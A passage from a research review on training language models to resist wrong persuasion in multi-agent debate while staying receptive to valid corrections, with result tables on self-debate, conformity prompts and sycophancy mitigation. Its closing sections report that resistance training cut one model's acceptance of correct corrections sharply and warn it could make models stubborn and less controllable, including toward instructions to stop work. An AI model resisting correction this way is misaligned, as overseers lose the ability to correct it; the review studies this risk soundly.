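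| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

Debate hardly improved on a vote after ordinary training, but it beat the vote by up to 4.9 points after self-debate training. Self-debate training also improved the vote itself and the score of an agent working alone, which rose from 52.7% to 56.3% for the 8B model.

Self-debate uses more computation per step, so Liu and colleagues also stopped training the 4B model after 125 steps instead of 200. Its vote before debate then scored a point below the ordinary model's, but after debate it led by 55.8% to 52.9%. This suggests that the model had learned something specific about using other solutions.

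The changes individual agents made point the same way. The next table compares the 4B model after ordinary training and after self-debate. The figures appear to be percentages of all answers:

| Questions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 7.5 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 6.1 |
| AMC 2023 | 3.5 → 1.5 | 8.5 → 14.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.3 → 0.7 | 4.7 → 10.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.7 → 1.5 | 2.0 → 6.2 |

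Beneficial changes rose on all four sets, and harmful ones fell on three. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the exact sizes of the gains on them are uncertain, even averaged over five runs.

The researchers did not test agents reconsidering their answers alone, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. They also did not report a vote among ten answers, which would take about as many responses as five agents answering twice. In a separate evaluation, a much larger vote by the trained 8B model averaged 65.0%, above the debate's 61.6%, but it used 32 answers per problem on three of the four sets.

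Debate could still make answers worse on easy questions. One MATH500 problem asks for a simpler form of (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which is 2k + 2. Most of the agents got it right before the debate, but another went on to find the coefficient of k, which the problem didn't ask for, and answered 2. After a round of debate, more agents gave the wrong answer, along with a long derivation. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, faulty responses dominate the text the agents read. In this example, wrong first responses averaged about 7,100 tokens and right ones about 2,200.

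### Where the training works best

Maths suits this training because an agent can check a disputed step. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, give good evidence that checking is what matters. They tested prompts, not training, on 23 open-weight models facing simulated peers who all gave the same answer.

Five prompts that demanded an immediate answer each raised either resistance or receptiveness and lowered the other. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered receptiveness by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one of the five to avoid this tradeoff. It told models to decide on the merits and to switch only for a reason they could name, but it still raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptiveness by 10.7.

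Asking models to work through the question first had a different effect, but only on some subjects:

| MMLU subjects | Resistance | Receptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Those where a model can derive the answer, such as maths and physics | 70.7% → 77.9% | 62.9% → 72.5% |
| Those that depend on recall | 76.3% → 77.1% | 57.9% → 56.7% |

The researchers distinguished the two groups after seeing a similar pattern across datasets, so the distinction needs a new test. It does fit the results of self-debate training. When Liu and colleagues tested their maths-trained models on common sense, sentence completion, medicine and human preferences, the average score after debate rose from 70.7% to 73.8%. Most of that gain came from better first answers. Debate had lowered the score by 1.2 points before training and raised it by 0.2 points afterwards, so training made debate on these subjects safer for the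 models but still of little benefit.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that, in seven of eight comparisons, models that saw peers' responses during training finished debates with more accurate individual answers than models that didn't. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 57.8% on maths after training with peers' responses, compared with 51.5% after training without them. Zhu and colleagues found that training agents to state and use confidence also improved both kinds of revision.

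A reward can also target changes of answer. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) gives a reward of 2a when an answer changes from wrong to right and −2a when it changes from right to wrong, where a grows in later rounds. But the reward applies to the decision whether to let a message through from one agent to another, so the agents themselves don't learn when to change their answers.

In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), debating agents trained alongside a partner that worked against them had slightly lower debate accuracy during training than agents with cooperative partners. This is unsurprising, since a hostile partner makes the task harder, and it doesn't show how well either kind of agent does with new partners.

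### Does resistance make a model harder to correct?

Training a model to hold firm may also make it reject people and agents who are right. Resist-only training had this effect on the 70B model, which accepted 61.5% of corrections before the training and 13.7% after. With balanced training, it accepted 68.7%, so a model can become more resistant without becoming less receptive to corrections, at least on trivia.

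Research on sycophancy has also found that models trained to resist users may reject correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer but added "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

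A hesitant user gives a model little reason to switch, so some of those refusals may have been reasonable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge a change by the evidence available at the time and not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. They compared how models responded to suggestions from a user and from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were right and half wrong:

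| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts the trusted source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much better than Sonnet 5 if we judge only how they treat users, but it was also far less willing to follow a good source, even when the source was correcting a mistake. Sonnet 5 has the opposite problem, since a model that adopts 98% of a source's answers will also adopt nearly all of the source's errors. The comparison doesn't prove that training against sycophancy caused Opus 5's reluctance, because Opus 5 may just be more confident in its own answers.

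Interventions on a single model are better evidence. When Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned models only about deferring to users, the models also became less willing to follow trustworthy sources. In open models, deleting a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also weakened the response to reliable corrections. Sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections seem to depend on some of the same mechanisms.

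Rewarding a model for both keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones doesn't always improve both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tests whether models resist unsupported pressure and whether they update on feedback containing real evidence. Several kinds of training and intervention improved one behaviour but worsened the other, even when optimised for both. The link between the two behaviours was stronger in some models and tasks than in others, which may partly explain why balanced training could improve both on trivia.

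*Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones also depends on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. A model that seems stubborn or easily swayed when it must answer immediately may behave differently when it can work through the problem first.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that their training could make models more "stubborn" and less controllable. They tested whether the models accept factual corrections, but not whether they still follow instructions. An instruction to stop work or do a task differently is neither true nor false, so learning to choose the more plausible of two answers doesn't teach a model when to follow an instruction.
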